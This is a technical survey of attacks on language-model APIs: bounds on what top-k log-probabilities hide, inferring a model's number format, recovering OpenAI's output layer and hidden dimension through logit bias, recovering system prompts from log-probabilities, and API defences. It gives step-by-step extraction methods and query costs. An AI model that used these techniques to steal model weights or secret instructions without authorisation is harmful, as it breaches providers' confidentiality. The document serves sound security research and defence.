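A language model API that returns the top 20 log-probabilities withholds those of every other token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists limits of 20 for GPT-4 and Gemini, 5 for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no log-probabilities for GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off returned the sampled token's log-probability, but that requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. Logit bias, if the API offers it, lets a customer push any token into the list. Without it, repeating a prompt returns mostly the same few likely tokens, and the customer cannot directly query the others.

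How much top-k truncation hides depends on whether the API returns log-probabilities or raw logits. With log-probabilities, the customer can add up the visible probabilities and subtract from one to get the hidden tokens' exact total probability. With raw logits, the customer can only compare the visible tokens with one another. OpenAI and Google return log-probabilities, but Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, warns that some APIs return raw logits that are easy to mistake for them.

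### The distributions that fit one answer

Nie and colleagues worked out which complete distributions over the vocabulary could have produced a given top-K answer. Take the harder case, where the API returns raw logits. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, K the number shown, t the smallest logit shown, and Z the sum of e^z over the shown logits z. A hidden token's logit can be anything up to t, since a larger one would have put the token in the list. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e^z, so the V − K hidden tokens together weigh somewhere between nothing and (V − K)e^t, against Z for the visible ones. The largest share of the probability they could hold is therefore

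$$U_K=\frac{(V-K)\,e^{t}}{Z+(V-K)\,e^{t}}$$

U_K is also the largest total variation distance between any two fitting distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. All the fitting distributions divide the visible share among the visible tokens in the same proportions, so they differ only in the size of the hidden share and in how the hidden tokens divide it. If two of them have hidden shares g and h, the distance between them is at most the larger of g and h, which can't exceed U_K. The distance equals U_K when one distribution gives the hidden tokens nothing and the other gives each of them the same probability as the last visible token.

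When the API returns true log-probabilities, the hidden share is known, and only its division among the hidden tokens is uncertain. The width then equals the hidden share, as long as there are enough hidden tokens to divide it in two ways that don't overlap, and real vocabularies have more than enough.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the API returns only the five most likely, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The other 99,995 tokens share the remaining 0.10, and none of them can have more than 0.02. One distribution consistent with this output gives 0.02 to each of five hidden tokens, and another gives 0.02 to each of five different ones. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.10.

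Now suppose the API returns only raw logits for the same five tokens. Adding a constant to every logit changes no probability, so the customer can shift them until Z is 0.90 and e^t is 0.02. The hidden tokens can then have a total weight of up to 99,995 × 0.02 = 1,999.9, so U_K is 1,999.9/2,000.8, or 0.9996. The customer knows that the most likely visible token is three times as likely as the next one, but its probability could be anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.667.

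The low extreme is unrealistic for a language model because it requires 99,995 tokens to tie for fifth place. U_K is a worst-case measure that limits what an extractor can guarantee, and a sensible guess will usually be much closer to the truth.

### Measured widths

Nie and colleagues computed U_K at 3,200 positions for their small mathematics model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B. The table also gives a lower limit on the error an extractor risks by choosing a single distribution. This error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average gap between the true and guessed log-probabilities over tokens drawn from the true distribution.

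| Tokens shown (K) | Mean U_K | Lower limit on worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 |

The error limit comes from the two extreme distributions, in which the hidden tokens hold either no probability or as much as possible. If the extractor reserves a share s of the probability for the hidden tokens, the error in the first case is −ln(1 − s). Reserving less lowers that error but raises the one in the second case. At a U_K of 0.908, the two errors are equal, at 0.538, when s is about 0.42. To guarantee an error of 0.1 or less, the extractor would need a U_K of about 0.25 or lower, which is far below the mean even with 100 tokens shown. The true worst-case error may be higher than the table's figures, because the hidden probability could be concentrated in a few tokens.

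U_K varied widely across positions. At K = 20 its standard deviation was 0.237, and since U_K can't exceed 1, many positions must have been close to 1 and a few far below. The low values occur where one token is almost certain. If the twentieth token has a probability of one in 100 million, even 151,916 hidden tokens tied with it would hold only 0.15% of the probability in total. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with a slightly smaller vocabulary, the mean U_K at K = 20 was 0.942.

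These widths apply to APIs that return raw logits. On the mathematics model, the tokens outside the top 20 held 17.6% of the probability on average, so the width for an API that returns true log-probabilities is 0.176, about a fifth of 0.908. Sneiderman's own small tests found a hidden share of 1.15% for GPT-4o-mini with 20 tokens shown and 30% for the much older GPT-2 with five. In open-ended writing, the tokens outside the top 20 held more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. The hidden share for multiple-choice answers was about a hundredth of that for open-ended text.

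The hidden share of the probability is also the chance that a randomly sampled token falls outside the list. According to Dong, Google's feature returns the chosen token's score as well as those of its top alternatives. With 17.6% of the probability hidden, about one sampled token in six would come with a score that the top 20 leaves out, unless the API discards unlikely tokens before sampling.

Researchers often fill in a missing token's log-probability with the smallest one shown, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does when a token appears in one answer and not in the next. This is reasonable for a few tokens near the cut-off, but doing it for the whole vocabulary in the five-token example would produce probabilities that add up to about 2,000.

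### An extractor who knows the base model

If a company built its product by fine-tuning an open model, an extractor who identifies that model can run it and read every logit. Nie and colleagues assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than ρ. Each hidden token then has its own ceiling, the lower of t and its base-model logit plus ρ. If a token's base logit is 10 below t and ρ is 2, its weight is at most e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, of the weight that a ceiling of t allows. Summing the exponentials of these ceilings, instead of using (V − K)e^t, gives a smaller width.

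At K = 20 the mean width fell from 0.908 to 0.492 with ρ = 1, to 0.573 with ρ = 2 and to 0.752 with ρ = 5. But the extractor can check the assumption that no change exceeds ρ only on visible tokens, and for this model it was often false. The largest change at a typical position was 4.25, so margins of 1 and 2 were too small at more than half of the positions, and a margin of 5 was too small at 21%. A narrow set doesn't help an extractor if the true distribution lies outside it, so the method suits models that fine-tuning has changed only slightly.

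### Why the bound stops at one position

U_K describes one answer at one position. Nie and colleagues prove that if the extractor fixes all the prompts in advance, and nothing links the distributions at different positions, getting answers at other positions doesn't make any one position less uncertain.

In a real language model, the logit lists at different positions all lie in the same low-dimensional space, so each one restricts what the others can be. A token hidden after one prompt may also be in the top 20 after another. The bound doesn't cover attacks that use these links. It also doesn't cover a customer who follows the model token by token through a whole answer, an approach that transferred most of the model's mathematical skill in the experiments of Nie and colleagues.

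*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack on APIs that return only the log-probability of each sampled token, the harshest truncation short of removing the scores. NightVision sends odd strings of emoji, Braille and mixed scripts, after which almost any token could come next, and repeats each prompt up to a million times. It keeps only the tokens that appeared under every retained prompt, which gives a complete table of log-probabilities, and estimates the hidden dimension from the number of independent rows. Across 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. To get within 30%, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as an attack that uses logit bias. The truncation therefore made the attack harder and the estimates imprecise, but didn't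 prevent extraction.

### Finding the number format from 20 values

Truncation leaves the visible values at full precision, and their last digits contain information about the computation that produced them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used these digits to identify the number format in which a model stores its logits.

Computers store numbers in formats that can represent only certain values. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can hold any whole number below 256 multiplied by a power of two. Between 2 and 4 its values are 1/64 apart, and between 16 and 32 they are 1/8 apart. Before returning log-probabilities, the software usually switches to 32-bit numbers, which are much finer, and subtracts a constant from every logit:

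$$\ln p_i = z_i - w, \qquad w=\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The subtraction shifts all the values off the coarse grid by the same amount, so anyone who finds the right w can add it back and recover the grid values. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the log-probabilities in an answer are −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828805. Adding 3.137399 gives 17/8, 49/64 and 79/256, all of which bfloat16 can represent exactly.

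Trying all 2³² possible 32-bit values for w takes hours, but Zhang and colleagues found a search that takes milliseconds. A 16-bit format has only 65,536 values, so the first logit must be one of them, and each possibility implies one candidate for w. The program adds each candidate to the second log-probability and discards it if the result isn't close to a value that the format can hold. It repeats this check with the remaining log-probabilities. With 20 log-probabilities in total, a wrong candidate almost never passes every check. The program tests the coarsest formats first and reports 32-bit if nothing coarser fits.

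All the values used in the search must come from a single answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, but this doesn't interfere with the search because the 20 values in one answer share the same w.

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 short prompts to each of ten models from OpenAI and Google. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the three GPT-4.1 models, they found bfloat16 logits on at least 97% of prompts for each model. This agrees with the steps of 0.125 in OpenAI's examples for gpt-4o-mini. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models, they found 32-bit logits on every prompt.

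The bfloat16 results are stronger evidence than the 32-bit ones. Twenty values are very unlikely to fit a coarse grid by accident, whereas a 32-bit result means only that no coarser format fitted. If a provider scales the logits in 32-bit arithmetic before applying softmax, the grid disappears and a 16-bit model looks like a 32-bit one. On a small open model, the test also misidentified one of the two common 8-bit formats as the other on 11% of prompts. The test doesn't show how the rest of the model runs, since providers can use different formats for different layers.

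Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an extractor gains little from this. It could be more useful to customers, who would see if a provider lowered a model's precision without telling them.

Visible scores can also reveal details of the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a picture contained a certain object, then trained simple classifiers on the scores for the one-word answer. The top two scores mostly revealed how noisy the picture was. Longer lists revealed the object's size and material, which weren't part of the question, and some details leaked even from a simulated top-20 API.

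### What rounding would change

Rounding a log-probability preserves the relative size of small values better than rounding a probability does. Rounding −4.2781 to two decimals gives −4.28, which changes the probability from 1.39% to 1.38%. Even for a token with a probability of one in a million, the error is at most about half a percent of its value, whereas rounding the probability itself to two decimals would give zero.

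Nie and colleagues note that rounding would change the set of fitting distributions but don't calculate by how much. In the five-token example with true log-probabilities, rounding to two decimals widens the set from 0.100 to about 0.104, and rounding to one decimal widens it to about 0.136. With raw logits, rounding to two decimals changes a U_K of 0.908 by less than 0.001. This rounding also hardly affects an extractor who knows the base model, because an error of 0.005 in a logit is small compared with a margin of 1 or more. In all these cases, truncation hides far more of the distribution than light rounding does.

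Rounding hides the number format more easily, though two decimals may not be enough. When a model's top logits lie between 16 and 32, bfloat16 makes every gap between them a multiple of 0.125, and rounding each log-probability to two decimals changes a gap by at most 0.01. An arbitrary gap would fall that close to a multiple only 16% of the time, so 19 gaps in a row would almost never do so by chance. Two decimals would hide this pattern for logits below 4, where the spacing is 1/64 or less. Hiding it for logits up to 32 requires rounding to one decimal, which can change each probability by 5%.

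Zhang and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the log-probabilities instead, which they say defeats their method entirely. A customer could try to average out the noise by repeating the prompt, but this would be difficult with a model like GPT-4.1, whose log-probabilities already vary between requests.

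## Recovering a language model's output layer with logit bias

A customer can use logit bias to reconstruct the full lists of logits that top-k truncation hides, and with enough of these lists can work out a model's hidden dimension and output layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models available in January 2024, before OpenAI changed its API.

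### Counting the hidden dimension

Suppose a tiny language model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and a hidden dimension of 2. Its output layer W has one row for each token: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and the hidden vector. The hidden vector (3, 1) gives logits of 3, 1, 4 and 5, and (1, 2) gives 1, 2, 3 and 0.

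For any hidden vector, the logit of C equals A's plus B's, and the logit of D is twice A's minus B's. Each list has four numbers, but all the lists lie in a plane. Someone who has never seen W can work out both rules from the first two lists, and a third list adds nothing. For example, the hidden vector (4, 3) gives 4, 3, 7 and 5, which is the sum of the first two lists.

The same is true of a real model such as Qwen3-0.6B, whose hidden dimension is 1,024. Once an outsider has 1,024 independent lists of its logits, every later list is a weighted sum of those. Log-probabilities can be used in place of logits, because within each list the two differ only by a constant, and subtracting the list's average from every entry removes that constant.

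Computers round numbers, so a new list is never exactly a weighted sum of the old ones. Extractors therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in a collection of lists and gives each direction a singular value, a measure of how far the lists spread along it. Directions that come from the hidden vector have much larger singular values than directions that come from rounding errors. The hidden dimension is the number of singular values, in descending order, before the largest proportional drop.

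Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose dimensions they knew. For Pythia-1.4B, the number of large singular values grew with each new prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048, the true dimension. For five of the six models, the average count was within one of the true dimension. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because about a dozen directions are so weak that they disappear at ordinary numerical precision. They reappeared when the model ran in 64-bit precision. Finding the dimension only requires logits for a fixed set of tokens slightly larger than the hidden dimension, and any such set will do.

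In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added random noise to the logits of a toy model with 64 dimensions. Even when the noise was about as large as the logits, the singular values still dropped off after the 64th, but the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. Rounding the outputs would add similar errors. Rounding log-probabilities to one decimal shifts them by about 0.03 on average, well within the range Khilar tested, so it probably wouldn't hide the dimension of a model like this one. Real models such as GPT-2 Small have some much weaker directions, so rounding would be more likely to make the estimated dimension a little too low.

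### From the dimension to the layer

The lists that reveal the dimension also give an outsider the output layer W multiplied by an unknown matrix G. In the four-token example, the outsider can put the first two lists side by side to get a table with rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This table is WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors.

With a real model, the extractor collects more lists than the hidden dimension h, arranges them as the columns of a matrix Q, and decomposes it:

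$$Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad U\Sigma = W G$$

Σ holds the singular values, and the extractor keeps only the h large ones. G is an unknown h × h matrix. The extra lists help average out numerical errors.

More queries can't remove G completely, because a second network that multiplied its hidden vectors by the inverse of G and used WG as its output layer would give identical answers through the API. To test their result, Carlini and colleagues used the true weights to find the best G and measured the remaining error. It was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the six open models, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialized layer.

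### Bringing hidden tokens into view

All of this requires logits for thousands of tokens, and OpenAI's API showed log-probabilities for only five. It also let customers set a bias for up to 300 tokens per query. The extractor picks a reference token R, usually the most likely one, and adds a large bias B to a hidden token i. Both tokens then appear in the answer, with log-probabilities

$$y_i = z_i + B - N, \qquad y_R = z_R - N$$

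where z is a token's original logit and N is the logarithm of the softmax sum after the bias. Subtracting one from the other removes N:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Suppose the API for the four-token model shows only the top two tokens. For the first prompt these are D and C, with logits of 5 and 4, while B, with a logit of 1, is hidden. The extractor adds a bias of 10 to B and sends the prompt again. The API now returns log-probabilities of −0.0037 for B and −6.0037 for D. The difference between the original logits of D and B is therefore −6.0037 + 0.0037 + 10 = 4, which matches the true value of 5 − 1. The formula in the paper subtracts the bias where it should add it, and would give −16.

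Since the API returned five log-probabilities, one query could measure the logits of four hidden tokens relative to the reference token. Revealing a hidden dimension of 2,048 requires the logits of at least 2,048 tokens on each of at least 2,048 prompts, which is about 4.2 million logits, or roughly a million queries. Recovering the whole layer requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary on each of those prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this comes to 205 million logits and 51 million queries.

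Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost by measuring logits for several prompts in each query. They gave one token, x, a bias large enough that the model always chose it, and gave four other tokens a smaller bias that put them in the top five without the model ever choosing them. The model then wrote x repeatedly. At each step, the text so far served as a new prompt, and the API returned log-probabilities for the next token. This saved money because gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query. Measuring four logits with a one-token answer used nine tokens, or 2.25 per logit, while a 100-token answer would use about 0.27 per logit.

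Rounding the log-probabilities would not stop an extractor willing to make more queries. With a large enough bias, token i has a probability of almost 1, and a small increase in the bias lowers the reference token's log-probability by the same amount. The extractor can therefore recover the missing digits by adjusting the bias until the rounded value changes, as with a rounded logistic regression. Each extra decimal takes three or four more queries per token, if the API always gives the same answer to the same query.

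### With only one log-probability

If the API returns only the top token's log-probability, the extractor can't get the log-probabilities of the reference token and the hidden token in the same response. It can work around this in two ways.

In the first, the extractor biases token i until it becomes the top token. The sum of all the original probabilities is 1, and this takes the place of the reference. If a is the log-probability that the API returns, the token's original probability is

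$$p_i = \frac{1}{e^{B-a}-e^{B}+1}$$

For token B in the example, with a bias of 10 and a log-probability of −0.0037, the denominator is 83.07 and the probability is 1.2%. But the calculation subtracts 22,026 from 22,109, so most of the digits cancel. At a bias of 20, the two numbers would be around 485 million and still differ by only 82, so their difference would depend on the last digits of the log-probability the API returns. Extending this method to five log-probabilities avoids using one of them as a reference, but it loses precision in the same way.

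The second method works even if the API allows only two values of logit bias, 0 and −1. The extractor asks once without a bias and once with −1 on token t. The bias makes t less likely, so every other token, including the top one, becomes slightly more likely. If the top token's log-probability is y before and y′ after, the probability of t is

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\,y-y'}-1}{1/e-1}$$

In the example, lowering B's logit by 1 raises the log-probability of D from −0.4197 to −0.4121, and the formula again gives 1.2% for B. The top token's log-probability rises by about 0.63 times the probability of the token whose logit is lowered, so a token with a probability of one in a million changes it by less than a millionth. Rounding to two decimals would therefore hide any token with a probability much below 1%, which is nearly all of the vocabulary. Light rounding has a large effect only on this version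 of the attack.

Carlini and colleagues measured how closely the logits from each method matched the true ones:

| Method | Log-probabilities per answer | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token and four others | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens without a reference | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of 0 or −1 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

The second method should have taken 0.2 queries per logit, but the researchers had to repeat many queries with a different bias because digits cancelled. Attacks that used logit bias without log-probabilities took between 3.7 and 10 queries per logit.

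### The attack on OpenAI's models

The researchers used the reference-token method on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions they recovered were exactly right, and asked them not to publish the numbers for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in use.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer |
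|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after the best change of coordinates. For the other three models, they recovered only the layer's dimension, to protect the weights. They later deleted all the data from the attack.

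Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently at about the same time. They call the space containing all of a model's outputs its image. OpenAI's API could return slightly different log-probabilities for the same query, perhaps because different machines answered it. They handled this by leaving two tokens without a bias. The gap between those tokens' log-probabilities stays the same whatever the bias on other tokens, so they could use it to tell which version of the output an answer belonged to.

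They collected nearly 6,000 lists from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, because companies often choose powers of two and faulty lists can only make the count too high. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, as most open models of that width do. The measurement gives only an upper limit, and the power-of-two argument is weak, since OpenAI's babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has 1,600.

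Knowing the image also makes top-k truncation less effective. In the four-token model, anyone who knows the two rules can work out the logits of C and D from those of A and B. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that knowing the image reduces the number of queries needed for a complete list from about 20,000 to 800. One customer could pay to find the image once and publish it for everyone else to use. Finlayson and colleagues think the leak does more good than harm, because customers can use it to notice when a provider changes a model without telling them, and hold the provider to account.

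### What the layer is worth

The output layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, it has 131 million parameters, less than 2% of the total. Someone who steals only this layer can't generate text, because the rest of the network computes the hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extract the layer below it. Finlayson and colleagues add that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

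The hidden dimension is an imperfect clue to a model's total size, because two models of the same width can have very different numbers of layers, and some models use only part of their parameters for each token. The singular values also reveal a few design details, such as which of two common kinds of normalization ada and babbage used.

A thief could learn more about the layer by fitting an ellipsoid to the logit lists. Normalization puts the hidden vectors close to the surface of a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. The fit reduces the unknown matrix G to a rotation, which more queries cannot determine. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), the fit worked on a model with a million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. At OpenAI's 2025 prices, collecting the lists would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and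 over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model.

Khilar argues that the attack can't recover the layers beneath the output layer because the outputs don't determine them. In a toy network with 64 dimensions, the inputs used only 8, so he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without altering any output. He also added two units that cancelled each other out, which meant an outsider couldn't tell how wide the layer was. These examples rule out exact weight recovery for that network. They matter much less to someone who only wants a copy that behaves the same, since the weights that can't be recovered don't affect its behaviour. Khilar hasn't proved a similar result for real architectures.

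### Whole models and hidden prompts

Logits also have low-rank structure beyond the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a table with a row for each prompt and columns for the logits that followed each of many possible continuations, such as the next-token logits after the prompt plus "and then she". For a range of open models, a table with far fewer independent rows closely approximated this one. The size of W doesn't explain this structure, because the structure covers whole stretches of text. It was also absent from a model they tested before training.

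If one prompt's row is nearly a weighted sum of other rows, an outsider can generate that prompt's continuation by querying only the other prompts. In a test on OLMo-1b, a small open model, the continuations clearly reflected the original prompt even when the other prompts were scrambled text. But finding the right weights first required querying the original prompt followed by other text.

An extractor who can get complete log-probability lists for any text can provably learn a close copy of a model whose probability table has exactly low rank. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary and the length of the text. Sampled text alone isn't enough in the worst case, because such a model can contain a noisy parity problem, which cryptographers believe is too hard to solve efficiently. Complete lists can therefore make an otherwise infeasible attack feasible,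 although ordinary language is unlikely to resemble the worst case.

Real models have only approximately low rank, so the same researchers extended the proof in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). The proof assumes that the approximation error falls quickly as the rank d rises, like 1/d raised to some large power. In OLMo2-1b, a real model, they measured the error falling like 1/d to the power of 0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times higher, so the guarantee doesn't apply to this model. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. The resulting text was readable but odd. For example, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

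Low rank has been more useful for recovering hidden prompts. Companies that build products on a language model often put secret instructions, called a system message, before the customer's text. These instructions affect every later token, so the log-probabilities contain information about them. Earlier attacks trained a second model to guess the prompt from the complete list of log-probabilities for the answer's first token, which has 100,277 entries for gpt-3.5-turbo. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, needed only about 4,600, because one more value than the hidden dimension is enough to determine the rest. This let them use many tokens of the answer, and parts of a prompt often show up only in later ones.

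After training on two million instructions to Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, the guessing model recovered 51% of new instructions word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On requests for code, which weren't in its training data, it recovered 60%, compared with 17%. Recovery rates were lower for Llama 3 Instruct, at 33% of instructions and 22% of code requests, possibly because Meta had trained it more thoroughly to follow instructions safely.

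System messages were much harder to recover than ordinary requests. On one collection, the guesses scored 38 out of 100 for word overlap, and extra training on 50 examples raised this to 51. The guessing model also worked poorly on models it hadn't been trained on. For Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 38 on ordinary instructions, while a method that uses only the model's text scored 61. Nazir and colleagues tested open models whose log-probabilities they could read directly. Against a commercial API, an attacker would need logit bias to collect thousands of values for every token of the answer, and removing that setting would block the attack.

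## Removing logit bias and log-probability access

The attacks on OpenAI's output layer combined two features of its API. Logit bias brought a hidden token into the list of top tokens, and log-probabilities showed exactly how far its logit was from the top token's. A provider can separate the two features, or remove one or both. For each restriction, the table gives the known attack that still works with the fewest queries, and how many queries it needs to measure one hidden token's logit.

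| Restriction | Cheapest remaining attack | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| None, five log-probabilities shown | Reference token | 0.25 |
| Compute log-probabilities before adding the bias | Bias alone | 3.7 |
| Refuse requests that use both features | Bias alone | 3.7 |
| Remove log-probabilities, keep the bias | Bias alone | 3.7 |
| Replace the bias with a list of banned tokens | Repeated sampling | more for rarer tokens |
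| Remove the bias, with or without log-probabilities | Repeated sampling | more for rarer tokens |

An extractor can use the same attack under three of these restrictions, so a provider choosing among them should mainly consider what honest customers would lose.

### Separating the bias from the scores

OpenAI now reports log-probabilities from before the bias is applied. Its API still adds the bias when it picks a token, but the bias no longer changes the top log-probabilities. In the four-token model from the previous section, where D and C are the likeliest tokens, adding 10 to B's logit would still make the model answer "B". The API would list D at −0.42 and C at −1.42, as it would without a bias, so the reference-token attack would reveal nothing. The attack that uses only biases of 0 and −1 also fails, because it relies on changes in the top token's log-probability.

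This restriction is incomplete if the API also reports the score of the token the model picked, even when that token is outside the normal list. The extractor can then force B with a large bias and read its original log-probability, −4.42, from a single answer. The provider therefore has to withhold the score of any token that wouldn't have made the list without the bias.

Honest customers lose little. A customer who limits the model's answers to four labels can still see the original probabilities of any of those labels in the top 20 and rescale them to add up to 1, but can no longer use a bias to bring a less likely label into the top 20.

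Refusing requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities reveals the same information, since a customer can send one request with a bias and another for the scores. It is a little worse for honest customers, who have to pay for two requests to get a constrained answer and its scores. Removing log-probabilities altogether hurts them much more, and it doesn't make the bias-only attack any harder if logit bias is still available.

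Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens would keep some of its uses. The researchers who attacked OpenAI's models proposed this and expected it to stop their attack, but whether it does depends on how the provider implements the list. Suppose the API for the four-token model shows the top two tokens and recalculates the probabilities after a ban. The customer sees D at 65.7% and C at 24.2%, then bans both and sees A at 88.1% and B at 11.9%. The two banned tokens held 89.9% of the original probability, so multiplying the new values by the remaining 10.1% gives A's and B's original probabilities, 8.9% and 1.2%. With 20 tokens shown per query and no limit on bans, a customer could recover the probabilities of all the tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary in 5,000 queries. The provider can prevent this by computing log-probabilities before the ban or by keeping the list short. With a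 limit of 300 bans, the customer would see only the 320 most likely tokens.

If the API withholds log-probabilities but still lets users ban answers, an extractor can ban the model's answer to see the next most likely one, and repeat this to rank the rest. This gives an order, such as D, C, A, B, but not the gaps between the answers' log-probabilities, which the method for finding the hidden dimension requires.

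A provider could also leave the API alone and change the model. The attack works because the hidden dimension is smaller than the vocabulary, so splitting the last layer in two with a nonlinear step in between would block it, but would also make the layer much larger. A smaller change is to add columns to the output layer and feed them random noise that is too weak to affect the answers noticeably but strong enough to look like extra dimensions. In a test on GPT-2 Small, this made a model with 768 dimensions appear to have 1,024. It hides the size, but the real directions are still present in the outputs. Running the model in lower precision doesn't help. The attack found the same dimension for Llama-7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, using the same number of queries.

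### Measuring logits with bias alone

The remaining attack needs a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at 0 the model always picks the token with the highest logit after the bias is added. The extractor first queries the model without a bias and notes the token it picks, then looks for the smallest bias on another token that makes the model pick that one instead. That bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits.

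In the four-token model, D has a logit of 5 and B has a logit of 1. The extractor wants to find the gap and knows only that it is less than 100. A bias of 50 on B produces the answer "B", so the gap is below 50. Biases of 25, 12.5 and 6.25 also produce "B", but 3.125 produces "D". The gap is therefore between 3.125 and 6.25, and two more queries narrow this to between 3.91 and 4.69. Each further query halves the range. For a gap known to lie within a range of width B, reaching a precision of ε takes

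$$\log_2\frac{B}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. Measuring each logit to 18 binary places would take about 25.

Searching for many tokens at once is far cheaper. Suppose the extractor adds 0.5 to C, 1.5 to A and 5 to B in one request. The totals are 5 for D, 4.5 for C, 4.5 for A and 6 for B, so the answer is "B". That single answer shows that B's total is at least as high as each of the others, which gives three inequalities:

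$$z_D-z_B\le 5,\qquad z_C-z_B\le 4.5,\qquad z_A-z_B\le 3.5$$

The true gaps are 4, 3 and 2. OpenAI's API allowed a bias on 300 tokens per request, so one answer could give 300 inequalities. From the inequalities collected so far, the extractor works out the smallest and largest value each logit could still have, and uses these ranges to set the next biases. Finding the ranges is the same calculation as finding the shortest routes between points on a map, and takes no longer than the API takes to reply.

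If the extractor sets each bias to the middle of its token's range, tokens whose ranges are still wide win most of the time, and the extractor rarely learns anything new about the others. A better rule raises each token by less, so that it has only about a 2% chance of beating the reference token. With 300 tokens besides the reference, the reference then has about a 1 in 301 chance of winning, which is an equal share.

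Carlini and colleagues compared the three versions:

| Bias-only attack | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, middle of each range | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, balanced chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The best version is more precise than two of the attacks that use log-probabilities, and falls short only of the reference-token attack's 23 bits.

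### The fewest queries possible

No attack on such an API can do much better, because each answer contains so little information. Suppose each of V logits is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width B, independently of the others, and the extractor wants to know all of them to within ε. There are B/ε values to distinguish for each logit, so the whole list contains V log₂(B/ε) bits. An answer is one of V tokens and can carry at most log₂ V bits. The number of queries is therefore at least

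$$\frac{V\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 V}$$

If the API accepts a bias on only N tokens at a time, each answer carries only about log₂ N bits. The minimum number of queries per logit then becomes

$$\frac{\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 N}$$

For a logit range of 100 and 300 biased tokens, the minimum number of queries per logit is 0.81 plus 0.12 for each binary place of precision. At 18 places, the minimum is about 3.0, and the attack used 3.7. The one-token search is slow because each answer is one of two tokens and so carries at most one bit, while an answer chosen from 301 tokens can carry up to 8.2 bits.

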